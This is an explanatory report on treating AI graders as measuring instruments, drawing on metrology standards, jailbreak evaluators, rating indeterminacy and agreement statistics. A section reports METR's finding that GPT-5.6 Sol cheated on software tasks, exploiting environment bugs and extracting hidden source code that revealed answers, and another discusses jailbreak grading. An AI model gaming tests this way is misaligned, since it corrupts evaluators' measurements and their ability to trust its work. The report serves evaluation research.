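# Calibrating and Accrediting AI Graders as Measuring Instruments

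## How laboratories earn trust in a reading, and what an AI grader does

An AI grader, also called an "LLM judge" or "autograder", is a language model that scores the output of another AI system. An evaluator gives it a transcript (the system's recorded output or session) and a rubric (the written criteria or score levels), and the model returns a grade, such as "correct", "harmless" or "three points out of five". AI developers, government institutes and independent testing firms use AI graders because large assessments produce more text than human experts can read. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), notes that a large language model often does the scoring in automated evaluations.

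Laboratories have long known how to establish whether an instrument's readings can be trusted. Their methods come from metrology, which *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) defines as the science of measurement and its application. Metrologists define what they want to measure, compare the instrument with references, correct for known errors, and state how much doubt remains. Outside assessors then check the laboratory. How much of this an evaluator can do with an AI grader is still an open question, and official guidance on AI evaluation answers only part of it.

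### The vocabulary, on a balance

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) offers two reference documents for free. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, JCGM (2012), wrote the third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM). The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) dates from 1993 and gives the mathematics for stating uncertainty.

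A laboratory balance illustrates most of the terms (the figures are invented). A technician wants to know the mass of a powder sample. That mass is the measurand, the "quantity intended to be measured". Before weighing the powder, she weighs a reference weight ten times. A better-equipped laboratory has already determined the mass of this weight, and its certified value is 100.0000 g, with a standard uncertainty (an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation) of 0.00025 g. Her ten readings have a mean of 100.0030 g and a standard deviation of 0.0004 g.

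The scatter shows her the balance's repeatability, which is how closely its readings agree over a short time when the procedure, operator, instrument, conditions and place stay the same. JCGM defines error as the measured value minus a reference value, and divides it into a random part, which varies unpredictably between repeats, and a systematic part, which stays constant or varies predictably. It calls an estimate of the systematic part bias. This balance has a bias of about +0.0030 g near 100 g, and averaging a hundred more weighings would not remove it.

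To calibrate a balance, a technician compares it with a reference weight, then uses the comparison to interpret new readings. When the powder reads 98.7412 g, she subtracts the bias and reports 98.7382 g, leaving the balance itself unchanged. If she instead ran the balance's internal routine so that it displayed 100.0000 g for the reference weight, that would be an adjustment, and she would have to calibrate again because the old relation between reading and mass would no longer hold. Verification provides evidence that an item meets a stated requirement. If her procedure tolerates errors of up to 0.005 g, the balance passes, even though it still reads 0.0030 g too high.

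She must also say how far the corrected figure could be off. JCGM sorts the contributions into Type A, which come from statistics on repeated readings, and Type B, which come from anywhere else, such as a certificate. Both types are combined as variances. The contributions here are 0.00025 g from the certificate, about 0.00013 g from the mean of the ten reference weighings, and 0.0004 g from the single weighing of the powder. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 0.0005 g. Doubling that gives a range that should cover the mass roughly 95% of the time, so the result is 98.7382 g ± 0.0010 g. Without the correction, her result would have been off by three times her stated uncertainty, and repeating the weighing would not have removed the error.

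Error and uncertainty are therefore different. The error of the powder's reading is its difference from the true value, which nobody can know exactly. The uncertainty is a stated spread of values that could reasonably belong to the measurand. According to JCGM, even the most refined measurement cannot shrink that spread to a single value, because any definition of a measurand has limited detail. JCGM calls the remaining spread definitional uncertainty. It is usually negligible for a mass but may well not be for "harmful help".

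The last term is traceability. The laboratory that issued the certificate calibrated the weight against a better standard, which had been calibrated against a better one still. A result is traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of such calibrations links it to a stated reference, with an uncertainty at each link. A documented chain can still contain a mistake. *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL* (2025) describes one at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the United Kingdom's national measurement institute. In 2015 a team at PTB, the German counterpart, presented a new amplifier for measuring very small currents. When NPL staff first analysed their calibration data for the amplifier, the results included an error in NPL's own resistance chain, which they later corrected. An error that high in a chain affects every calibration below it,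 and repeating measurements at the lower levels cannot expose it. Finding it requires comparing results with those of an independent laboratory.

Machine-learning researchers use "calibrated" and "accuracy" differently from JCGM's vocabulary. They call a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. An AI grader that is calibrated in this sense can still give a badly wrong count. If it assigns a 30% probability of harm to each of 100 responses, and 30 of them are harmful, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off at 50% it flags none. In machine learning, accuracy is a number, the share of answers that are correct, whereas in JCGM's vocabulary it is a closeness of agreement that takes no numerical value.

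### The laboratory behind the instrument

A calibrated balance does not guarantee a good result, because the technician may pick the wrong method or mix up two samples. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, deals with the whole operation. It first appeared in 1999 and the current version dates from 2017. In outline, a laboratory that follows it has to show four things:

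- its people are competent for the work they do;
- its equipment is fit for the purpose, with calibrations traceable to suitable references;
- it can justify its methods, although it remains free to choose its own procedures;
- it keeps checking that its results are valid, for instance by comparing them with those of other laboratories.

A laboratory's own claim to be competent is limited evidence, so accreditation bodies send assessors. Australia founded the first such body in 1947, and most countries now have one. IAS (2022), from the International Accreditation Service in the United States, defines assessment as the process by which an accreditation body determines a laboratory's competence, against named standards and "for a defined scope of accreditation". Accreditation for weighing therefore doesn't cover blood tests. Accreditation bodies follow a standard too, ISO/IEC 17011, and an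 international arrangement lets them recognise each other's decisions. A customer can therefore accept a certificate from a laboratory on another continent without visiting it.

Laboratories earn accreditation for specific tasks. Under this standard, an AI grader could not be accredited by itself, just as a balance is not. At most, a laboratory could earn accreditation for a test that uses an AI grader.

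### One grading call, step by step

In an invented example, a testing laboratory sends 1,000 risky requests to an AI model, some about making toxic gases and others about breaking into computer networks. It saves the responses and wants to know what share give harmful help. An AI grader reads them all and flags 120.

Before grading begins, someone decides whether each transcript will contain only the model's response or also the request and perhaps the model's intermediate reasoning. The transcript is then graded against a rubric. Under one such rubric, a response might count as harmful help if it gives a non-expert usable steps beyond what an ordinary web search would turn up. A short program inserts the rubric and transcript into a fixed prompt template, which also includes instructions for how the grader should answer, for example by giving reasons and ending with a one-word label.

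The program sends the prompt to the grader model, often through another company's servers, and the model generates its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its *Best Practice* of July 2026 that outputs still vary when the randomness is set to zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. The warning is about the model under test, but an AI grader runs on the same kind of system.

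The grader returns text, and a parser, usually a few lines of code, searches it for the verdict. Occasionally the parser finds none, because the grader refused to discuss the toxic gas or wrote "borderline" where the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no". If the code counts every such case as unflagged, it records parsing failures as safe results, and readers can't tell this from the final figure.

The last step is to combine the verdicts. With one verdict per response, 120 flags in 1,000 responses give a rate of 12%. If the laboratory had graded each response three times, it could have counted a response as harmful when at least one verdict was "harmful", or only when at least two were. The two rules would usually give different percentages for the same responses. The network points out that the choice of aggregation method changes what an evaluator measures.

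The measuring instrument is thus the whole grader configuration, made up of the model version, prompt, rubric, sampling settings, parser and serving system. Changing any part can shift the readings, as adjusting a balance does. An evaluator who rewords the prompt until the grader agrees better with human experts has adjusted the instrument, and must calibrate it again before reporting anything.

Repeating the whole procedure on the same 1,000 responses might give 117 flags, or 124. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes testing whether a grader is steady enough to count as an instrument before comparing it with human judgement. One check is whether the grader's ratings stay consistent when the prompt varies. The other estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality. A value of 0.7 means that 70% does and the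 remaining 30% is measurement error. Only a grader that passes is then compared with people.

Passing does not rule out bias. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that an estimate from raw grader outputs is systematically biased, because the grader raises some false flags and misses some true cases. The 120 flags are a reading, as 98.7412 g was, and the laboratory does not yet have a result.

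Evaluators of frontier systems use AI graders in several such ways. Graders score open-ended answers, which have no answer key, against rubrics that the evaluators develop with subject experts. Evaluators also use graders to scan long transcripts for cases where a model cheated on a task, refused it, or remarked that it was probably being tested. When evaluators test safeguards, they use graders to count harmful responses, as in the invented example.

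### What official guidance asks of evaluators

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first of the two main documents, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the document covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes these evaluations as "a common measurement instrument", so by "instrument" it means the whole benchmark, which may include an AI grader. NIST released the document as an initial public draft for voluntary use, with comments open until 31 March. It appears not to have issued a final version since, and the international network was still citing the draft in July.

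Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST in a comment to make reliability an objective in its own right, arguing that accuracy is necessary but insufficient. They meant the reliability of the systems under test, but an evaluator could fairly ask the same of a grader. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 applies a family of regression models to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to better quantify the uncertainty of the scores. Those benchmarks have answer keys, so the scores depend little on a grader's judgement.

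The July 2026 guidance goes further on graders. It comes from a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since added "measurement" to its name. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as the network's first on best practice, written for third-party evaluators and meant to complement the NIST draft.

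The network wants evaluators to treat the decision to automate grading as a separate design step, because automation shifts evaluations towards what a machine can score easily and away from what the evaluator wants to know. Evaluators who use an AI grader should validate its outputs against human judgements on a representative sample. They may also use several graders or rubrics and compute how far they agree, and they should consider a simple rule-based program as an alternative to an AI grader where the outputs allow it. When they compare models, they should keep the rubric and grader the same. They should save the logs of both the grader and the tested model, and record versions, providers and settings.

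A metrologist would find much of this familiar but would also notice gaps. The network does not say how large the human sample should be or what level of agreement a grader must reach. Beyond mentioning one statistical technique, it does not say what to do with the original score when the grader and humans disagree. It tells evaluators to check "the bias and calibration of the grader" without saying which meaning of calibration it intends. It also leaves out the interpretation of results and safeguard testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses. The laboratory with 120 flags is running that kind of test, so it can borrow the advice but cannot claim that the network wrote it for such a case.

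Some recent evidence supports the advice to check graders against people. Scale AI, a data company, worked with NIST's AI centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to build a benchmark of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that can be used for good or harm. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and found "significant" variation between the models' and experts' ratings of how severe the questions were. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. The evidence is indirect, because the models were rating questions rather than grading transcripts and the article gives no figure for the disagreement. But a grader that flags harmful chemistry help has to make a closely related judgement about severity.

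More guidance is coming, though it isn't mainly about graders. In November 2026 NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, and "SI" here means super intelligence, not the International System of Units.

### Calls for a metrology of AI

Several groups have asked for something more systematic. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, called for a metrology of AI. In August 2026 Jake Taylor, who set up the NIST centre and now runs an AI company, asked for public, standardised testing tools. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he argues that AI capabilities are growing faster than people's capacity to check them, a gap he calls "verification asymmetry". He uses "verification" to mean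 checking in general, not in the narrower sense defined in the VIM. He wants formal reasoning checks built into the tools, and cites mathematical results from an OpenAI system that came with independently checkable proofs. This approach suits mathematics, but a response about toxic gas comes with no proof, so a person or an AI grader has to judge it.

Other researchers start from the social sciences. Hanna Wallach and colleagues argue in the title of a 2025 position paper that evaluating generative AI systems is a social science measurement challenge. A year earlier, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed a shared standard for valid measurement of such systems. The network lists both works in its bibliography. The technician with the balance could order a reference weight without arguing about what mass is, but a psychologist who measures anxiety with a questionnaire has to define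 anxiety first and then defend the claim that the questions measure it. "Harmful help" is closer to anxiety in this respect, so an evaluator has to define it before anyone can prepare a reference for the grader.

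## Defining what the grader is supposed to measure

Even physical quantities need careful defining. The GUM (JCGM, 2008) gives the example of the thickness of a sheet of material at a stated temperature. A technician measures the sheet with a micrometer at one place and corrects for the micrometer's known errors, the temperature and the slight pressure of the jaws. Her answer is right for that place, but elsewhere on the sheet she would get a different answer that is equally right, because the definition doesn't say where to measure.

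Suppose the thickness varies across the sheet with a standard deviation of 0.012 mm, and the micrometer has a standard uncertainty of 0.002 mm (both figures are invented). The combined standard uncertainty is about 0.0122 mm. A micrometer with a tenth of the uncertainty would reduce that only to 0.0120 mm. The remainder is definitional uncertainty, which JCGM describes in the VIM as the practical minimum for any measurement of that measurand. To get below it, the technician has to rewrite the definition, for instance as the mean thickness over nine marked places, which is a slightly different quantity.

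A more detailed definition is not always worth the effort. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) borrows the example of a drilled hole, for which "diameter" may be a good enough definition in rough work, but at high accuracy the hole's imperfections start to matter. JCGM advises including enough detail to make the remaining uncertainty negligible relative to the accuracy the user needs, but concedes that this is sometimes impracticable. It also warns that a poorly specified measurand can make laboratories disagree about what is ostensibly the same quantity. Two firms that each report a "harmful response rate" for the same AI model could easily disagree for this reason.

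### Harm: refusal, detail and danger

Suppose a laboratory builds three AI graders to count harmful responses. The refusal grader flags every response that does not open with a refusal. The detail grader flags responses with specific, usable-looking instructions. The danger grader flags responses that would bring a real person closer to causing harm. Here is how they would grade three invented responses to requests about a toxic gas:

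| Response | Refusal grader | Detail grader | Danger grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a refusal, then lists specific steps that would not work | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Answers willingly, with general facts from a school textbook | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Declines to give instructions, but corrects the one mistake in the user's own plan | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |

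The three graders each flag a third of the responses, but no two flag the same response. Matching flag rates are therefore weak evidence that two graders measure the same thing.

Researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) have tried several definitions of a successful attack. Early studies counted an attack as a success if the response did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. That test is easy to run and reproducible, but Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful.

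HarmBench and StrongREJECT were two influential replacements. HarmBench trained a classifier to determine whether a response is an instance of a described harmful behaviour. StrongREJECT was designed to address responses that look compliant but contain little of use. Its grader gives refusals a score of zero, rates other responses for how specific and convincing they are, and combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Neither tool checks whether the instructions would work. A detailed recipe that doesn't work could therefore score well on both of StrongREJECT's ratings, which puts StrongREJECT close to the detail grader in the table.

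The choice of definition also changes labels on individual responses. *CourtGuard* (2026) examines cases where its system, which grades responses against a written policy, disagreed with HarmBench's labels. HarmBench requires an unambiguous instance of the harmful behaviour, whereas under CourtGuard's policy actionable help is often enough, even with a disclaimer or a hypothetical framing. Some of the disputed responses began with a refusal and then gave operational guidance. The paper attributes a few of the differences to causes such as non-English text, and most of the rest to definitions. That explanation favours the developers, because a difference in definition does not count as an error by their system. Testing it would require grading the disputed responses by hand under both definitions.

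Newer tools break the judgement into parts. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one. JailMeter extracts the relevant passages, then judges whether they capture the harmful intent and answer it completely enough. Mu ran six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses and found that JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongREJECT came second on both sets, at 89.5% and 93.0%, followed by HarmBench. The older tools are therefore not obsolete, and researchers still use all of them.

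These percentages also depend on how success is defined. In one set, human raters could label a response "failed", "partially successful" or "successful", and Mu counted partial success as success. Counting it as failure could have changed every evaluator's score. Mu also notes that JADES's developers built one set and JailMeter's developers built the other, so each set may share assumptions with its developers' evaluator. JADES also came first on JailMeter's set, which suggests that shared assumptions don't fully explain its ranking.

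### Rubric compliance and items with two right answers

Evaluators often ask an AI grader whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. The measurand is then compliance with the rubric, and its definition is only as complete as the rubric's wording. For example, a criterion might require that an answer "supports its claims with appropriate sources", and an answer to a health question might make four claims and cite sources for two of them. The answer passes if one source is enough but fails if every claim needs one. If the sources must also exist and support the claims, the grader can't tell from the transcript alone whether the answer passes, and it can only guess unless it has a way to look them up.

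*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two causes of task indeterminacy. A task is ambiguous when the rater lacks the context to tell what the writer meant, and vague when a concept such as "stereotype" has no clear definition. More context helps with ambiguity, but a vague criterion needs rewriting.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases where a single rater would accept more than one answer. They call this rating indeterminacy, and it differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater is sure of a different answer. Most rating tasks hide it because they force raters to pick one option. Suppose ten people rate whether a response is toxic, and six say "yes" and four say "no". Six people may be sure that it is toxic and four sure that it is not, but the same votes could come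 from ten people who all think both answers are reasonable, six of whom happened to lean towards "yes". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people rate, nobody can recover the underlying views from forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit.

AI graders differ in how they resolve such cases. When graders that had answered "not fluent" on a summary-fluency task could choose both answers, their estimated probability of also accepting "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. A laboratory that picks its grader by agreement with forced human choices can therefore pick a poor one. In the worst cases, graders chosen this way performed about 30% worse than graders chosen by comparing sets of acceptable answers. On toxicity, the forced-choice method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second from last, although Mistral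 Small was the best grader by the other method.

However, the researchers didn't ask the human raters which answers they would have accepted, but simulated this from the forced choices, using a range of values taken from the AI graders. The experiments show that rankings can reverse, but the 30% figure depends on people behaving somewhat like the simulation.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If that is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every answer they could defend. An evaluator who already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings were enough to select graders almost as well as with complete data.

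### Uplift is not in the transcript

An evaluator measures uplift by comparing how often people succeed with a model and how often similar people succeed without it. A transcript records only what the model wrote to one user, not what she would have managed alone or whether she could carry out the instructions at a laboratory bench. An AI grader that reads transcripts therefore cannot measure uplift, however accurate it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves uplift studies out of its guidance on automated evaluation and describes them as comparisons with a "status quo" such as an internet search.

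Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

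Under this definition, the estimated uplift is minus 1.4 percentage points. But the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to estimate the uplift precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Other outcomes from the same trial look more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a gain of about 1.4 times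 for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The registered outcome suits someone worried about a lone novice who finishes the whole sequence. Progress through the steps may matter more to someone worried about a group that could take over where the novice gets stuck. Hong and colleagues named their main outcome beforehand, so they could not choose whichever definition gave the most striking result. The comparison group is also part of the definition. Comparing a new model with last year's models, which many people already use, would measure a different uplift. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it gives no direct estimate for current ones.

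An AI grader could still help with such a study by reading the participants' chat logs. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave participants step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. A grader could count such errors, but the count would be a proxy. The network asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the property of interest directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts a later outcome. Until someone shows that counts of "harmful help" predict what people achieve in a laboratory, they are only conceptually related to uplift.

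### One model, three time horizons

A scoring rule can change a result far more than the statistical uncertainty suggests. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR reports results as a 50% time horizon. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWEEK, 2026) explains that this estimates how long people need for tasks that the AI agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can run.

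GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the figure describes |
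|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Success within the rules |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success on attempts with no detected cheating |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Passing the task by any means |

METR used the same recorded attempts each time, but the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. The interval around 11.3 hours covers neither of the other estimates because it reflects only the uncertainty that remains after METR chose a rule. Discarding the cheating attempts also removed all data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps explain why that interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

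An employer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do would naturally count cheating as failure. For someone assessing whether the model could break out of a restricted environment, finding an exploit is evidence of that ability. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so a full definition also has to specify that wording.

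### Writing the measurand down

The testing laboratory with 1,000 responses and 120 flags can define its measurand in the following steps, which draw on the network's advice about objectives and JCGM's test of sufficient detail.

1. State the decision that the result will inform, and the smallest difference that would change it. A developer choosing between two safeguards may care about a gap of two percentage points.
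2. Say what the percentage is a percentage of. It could describe these 1,000 saved responses, or all the responses that the model would give to requests of this kind under stated settings.
3. Write out the property in terms that a stranger could apply. For harmful help, this means saying who the user is, how much of a procedure counts, whether the steps must be correct, and how much web searching to allow for in the comparison.
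4. List what the definition leaves out, and split a property with several parts into separate measurands. Refusal and danger, for example, should each have their own figure.
5. Give a rule for cases where two answers are reasonable, such as a "maybe" label, and say how these cases enter the total.
6. Ask two people to apply the draft independently to some borderline responses, and to explain each disagreement. If they understood a phrase differently, rewrite it. If one of them overlooked something, leave the wording alone.
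7. Fix the text before the AI grader runs, and keep it with the results.

The laboratory might end up with the definition "the share of the 1,000 saved responses whose text gives a person with school-level science at least one correct step towards causing serious injury, which that person would not find in 30 minutes of web searching". This is clumsy and leaves "serious" undefined, but two people who disagree about a response can identify which phrase they disagree about.

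Whatever stays open contributes to the definitional uncertainty, and the laboratory can estimate that part by grading the same responses under each reasonable reading. Suppose its original rubric did not say whether one step was enough, or whether the steps had to be correct. It writes four versions of the rubric and runs the grader with each (the counts are invented):

| | Steps need not be correct | Steps must be correct |
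|---|---|---|
| One step is enough | 120 flags | 94 flags |
| The whole procedure is required | 88 flags | 62 flags |

The rate ranges from 6.2% to 12.0%, depending on how the definition is read. If the laboratory treats every value in that range as equally likely, the standard uncertainty from the definition is the width of the range divided by the square root of 12, or about 1.7 percentage points. The chance variation from sampling 1,000 responses is about 1.0 point. Ten times as many responses would reduce the chance variation to about 0.3 points but would not change the definitional uncertainty. The laboratory includes the definitional uncertainty in its uncertainty budget with the other components.

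Part of the spread in this estimate is grader error, because the grader makes mistakes under every version of the rubric and may make more under some than others. People can check this by grading a smaller sample by hand under each version. The range will be too narrow if the laboratory overlooks a reading that a customer would find natural. The laboratory should settle the list of readings before it sees any counts, or it will be tempted to drop the inconvenient ones.

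This kind of spread makes sense only when the readings are variants of one question. Averaging METR's 11.3 hours with its 270 hours would produce a number of no use to anyone, as would averaging a refusal rate with a danger rate. In such cases the laboratory should report each figure separately, with its own name and uncertainty.

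## Choosing a scale: categories, ranks and numbers

Once the laboratory has defined harmful help, it must choose the form of the grade. The grader could sort responses by type of harm, rate each one from 1 to 5, or count its correct steps. A computer can store all three as numbers and average them, but some of those averages are meaningless.

| Kind of property | Example | Comparisons that make sense | Summaries that fit |
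|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Chemical, biological or cyber harm | Same or different | Counts, shares, the most common label |
| Ordinal | Severity from 1 to 5 | Also higher or lower | Also the median, and the share at or above a level |
| Quantity with a unit | Number of correct steps | Also how much more, and how many times as much | Also the mean and standard deviation |

If the laboratory codes chemical harm as 1, biological as 2 and cyber as 3, an average of 2 does not mean that the responses are biological. Yes-or-no verdicts can be averaged, however, because if "harmful" is 1 and "not harmful" is 0, the average is the share of harmful responses. The laboratory can therefore do arithmetic with the 12% flag rate, although each of the 1,000 verdicts behind it is only a label.

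### An average that depends on the labels

Ratings from 1 to 5 cause more trouble because they look like numbers. Suppose a grader rates how much harmful help two AI models give, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete working help). Model A gets 40% ones and 60% fives, and model B gets only threes. A's mean is 3.4 and B's is 3, so A looks worse.

The rubric only ranks the levels from least to most harmful, so the labels 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 fit it as well as the original ones. With the new labels, A's mean is still 3.4 but B's is 4, so B looks worse even though no response has changed.

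The mean rating equals the lowest label plus, for each higher level, the gap between its label and the one below times the share of responses at or above that level. One model therefore has the higher mean under every order-preserving set of labels only if its share is at least as high as the other's at every level and higher at one or more. Here, 60% of A's responses and all of B's are at level 2 or above, but 60% of A's and none of B's are at level 4 or above, so which model has the higher mean depends on the gaps. The gaps express how bad partial help is compared with complete help. Someone has to decide that on grounds of harm, but using the usual labels 1 to 5 makes the gaps equal without stating that judgement. Scores that combine several ratings, such as StrongREJECT's, rest on a similar assumption.

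The laboratory can avoid the problem by publishing the share of responses at or above each level. The median also picks out the same level after relabelling, but it leaves out much of the distribution. A's median is 5, and would still be 5 if 49% of its responses were harmless.

### Whether a grader measures anything

Under the third edition of the VIM, a grader that labels responses "harmful" is not measuring, because it reports a nominal property, which JCGM defined as one that has no magnitude. Gunnar Nordin reproduces the accompanying note in JCGM's *An overview of the VIM4* (2021): "Measurement does not apply to nominal properties".

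Clinical laboratories needed terms for nominal properties because they determine blood groups and identify bacteria every day. Their international federation (IFCC) and the chemists' union IUPAC issued a vocabulary for this work, which Nordin and colleagues published in 2018. It calls the process of finding a nominal property's value "examination". JCGM's working group drew mainly on this vocabulary for a new chapter in the fourth edition of the VIM. The chapter's 20 entries include the examinand (the counterpart of the measurand), the examined value, and standards, calibration, traceability and uncertainty for examinations.

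For one response in the laboratory's set, the examinand is whether it gives harmful help, and the examined value might be "harmful". The uncertainty of that value would make more sense as a probability that the label is wrong. It cannot be a plus-or-minus figure, because there is no scale between harmful and not harmful.

The fourth edition is not yet in force. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee decided in January to send the final draft to its member organisations for a six-month vote, with only editorial changes to follow. ISO and IEC, the two standards bodies among those members, set their ballot for 21 April to 14 July and do not appear to have announced a result. BIPM's *JCGM-WG2:VIM* (2026) lists the working group's next meeting for 7 to 11 December, with no public documents.

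The ballot draft of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* keeps the existing definition of measurement, following consultation with the member organisations. It also keeps ordinal properties among the quantities, so rating severity from 1 to 5 counts as measurement but labelling the type of harm does not. One commenter on earlier drafts wanted to widen "quantity" to cover anything that people can compare by ratio, order or equivalence, and to delete the new chapter. In replies published by BIPM, the working group refused because "nominal quantity" would break with a century of usage and treat "quantity" as a synonym for "property". Another commenter complained that the draft neglects people in health care and education who work with ordinal ratings every day, and the group partly agreed.

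The new chapter matters more to an evaluator than the dispute over the word. The drafters treat counts and ratios of counts as quantities, so a flag rate is a quantity. If the members approve the chapter, laboratories will also have recognised terms for calibrating and tracing individual labels. JCGM's other working group, which maintains the GUM, held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and concluded that uncertainty matters in AI classification and examination tasks.

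### Counting agreement

For nominal grades the basic tool is the confusion matrix, which sets the grader's labels against reference labels. In this invented example, experts and a grader have both labelled 1,000 responses:

| | Grader flags | Grader does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Experts say not harmful | 90 | 810 | 900 |

They agree on 900 responses, or 90%. A grader that never flagged anything would also agree on 90%, so raw agreement is a poor guide. Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

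κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if the grader and the experts kept their overall shares of each label but assigned the labels independently. The grader flags 18% and the experts 10%, so C is 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.756, and κ is 0.144 / 0.244, or 0.59. A grader that never flags anything has a κ of 0.

But kappa also depends on how common harm is in the sample. The grader in the table catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If those two rates stay the same and only the mix of responses changes, the results are:

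| Harmful responses in the sample | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 |

An evaluator who builds a balanced test set can therefore report a kappa of 0.80 for a grader that would score 0.14 on the responses it will grade in use. The full confusion matrix is worth publishing because readers can calculate both error rates from it, and those rates are needed to correct the flag rate later.

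For ordinal grades, calling a 5 a 1 should count as a worse mistake than calling it a 4. Quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK) charges each disagreement the square of its distance:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

O is the observed share of responses that the experts put at level i and the grader at level j, E is the share expected by chance, and the sums run over all pairs of levels. Mistaking a 5 for a 1 counts 16 times as much as an error of one level. The squares treat the levels as equally spaced, which is the same assumption that spoiled the comparison of models A and B. With two levels, QWK is the same as ordinary kappa.

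*Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from the American testing organisation ETS, warns that shorter scales tend to produce higher exact agreement but lower QWK. A kappa from a yes-or-no grader is therefore not comparable with a QWK from a five-level one.

### Separating the response from the grader

Kappa measures agreement between two sets of grades but does not show why they differ. For example, one grader may be stricter than another but rank the responses identically. Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and questionnaires, have models that estimate strictness separately.

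In a cumulative model, each response has an underlying quality on a continuous scale, and thresholds cut that scale into levels. The log odds that a response gets level c or higher equal its quality minus the grader's severity minus the threshold for c. The test of grader reliability in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a model of this type. The many-facet Rasch model compares neighbouring levels instead:

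log [P(level c + 1) / P(level c)] = quality − grader severity − criterion severity − threshold c

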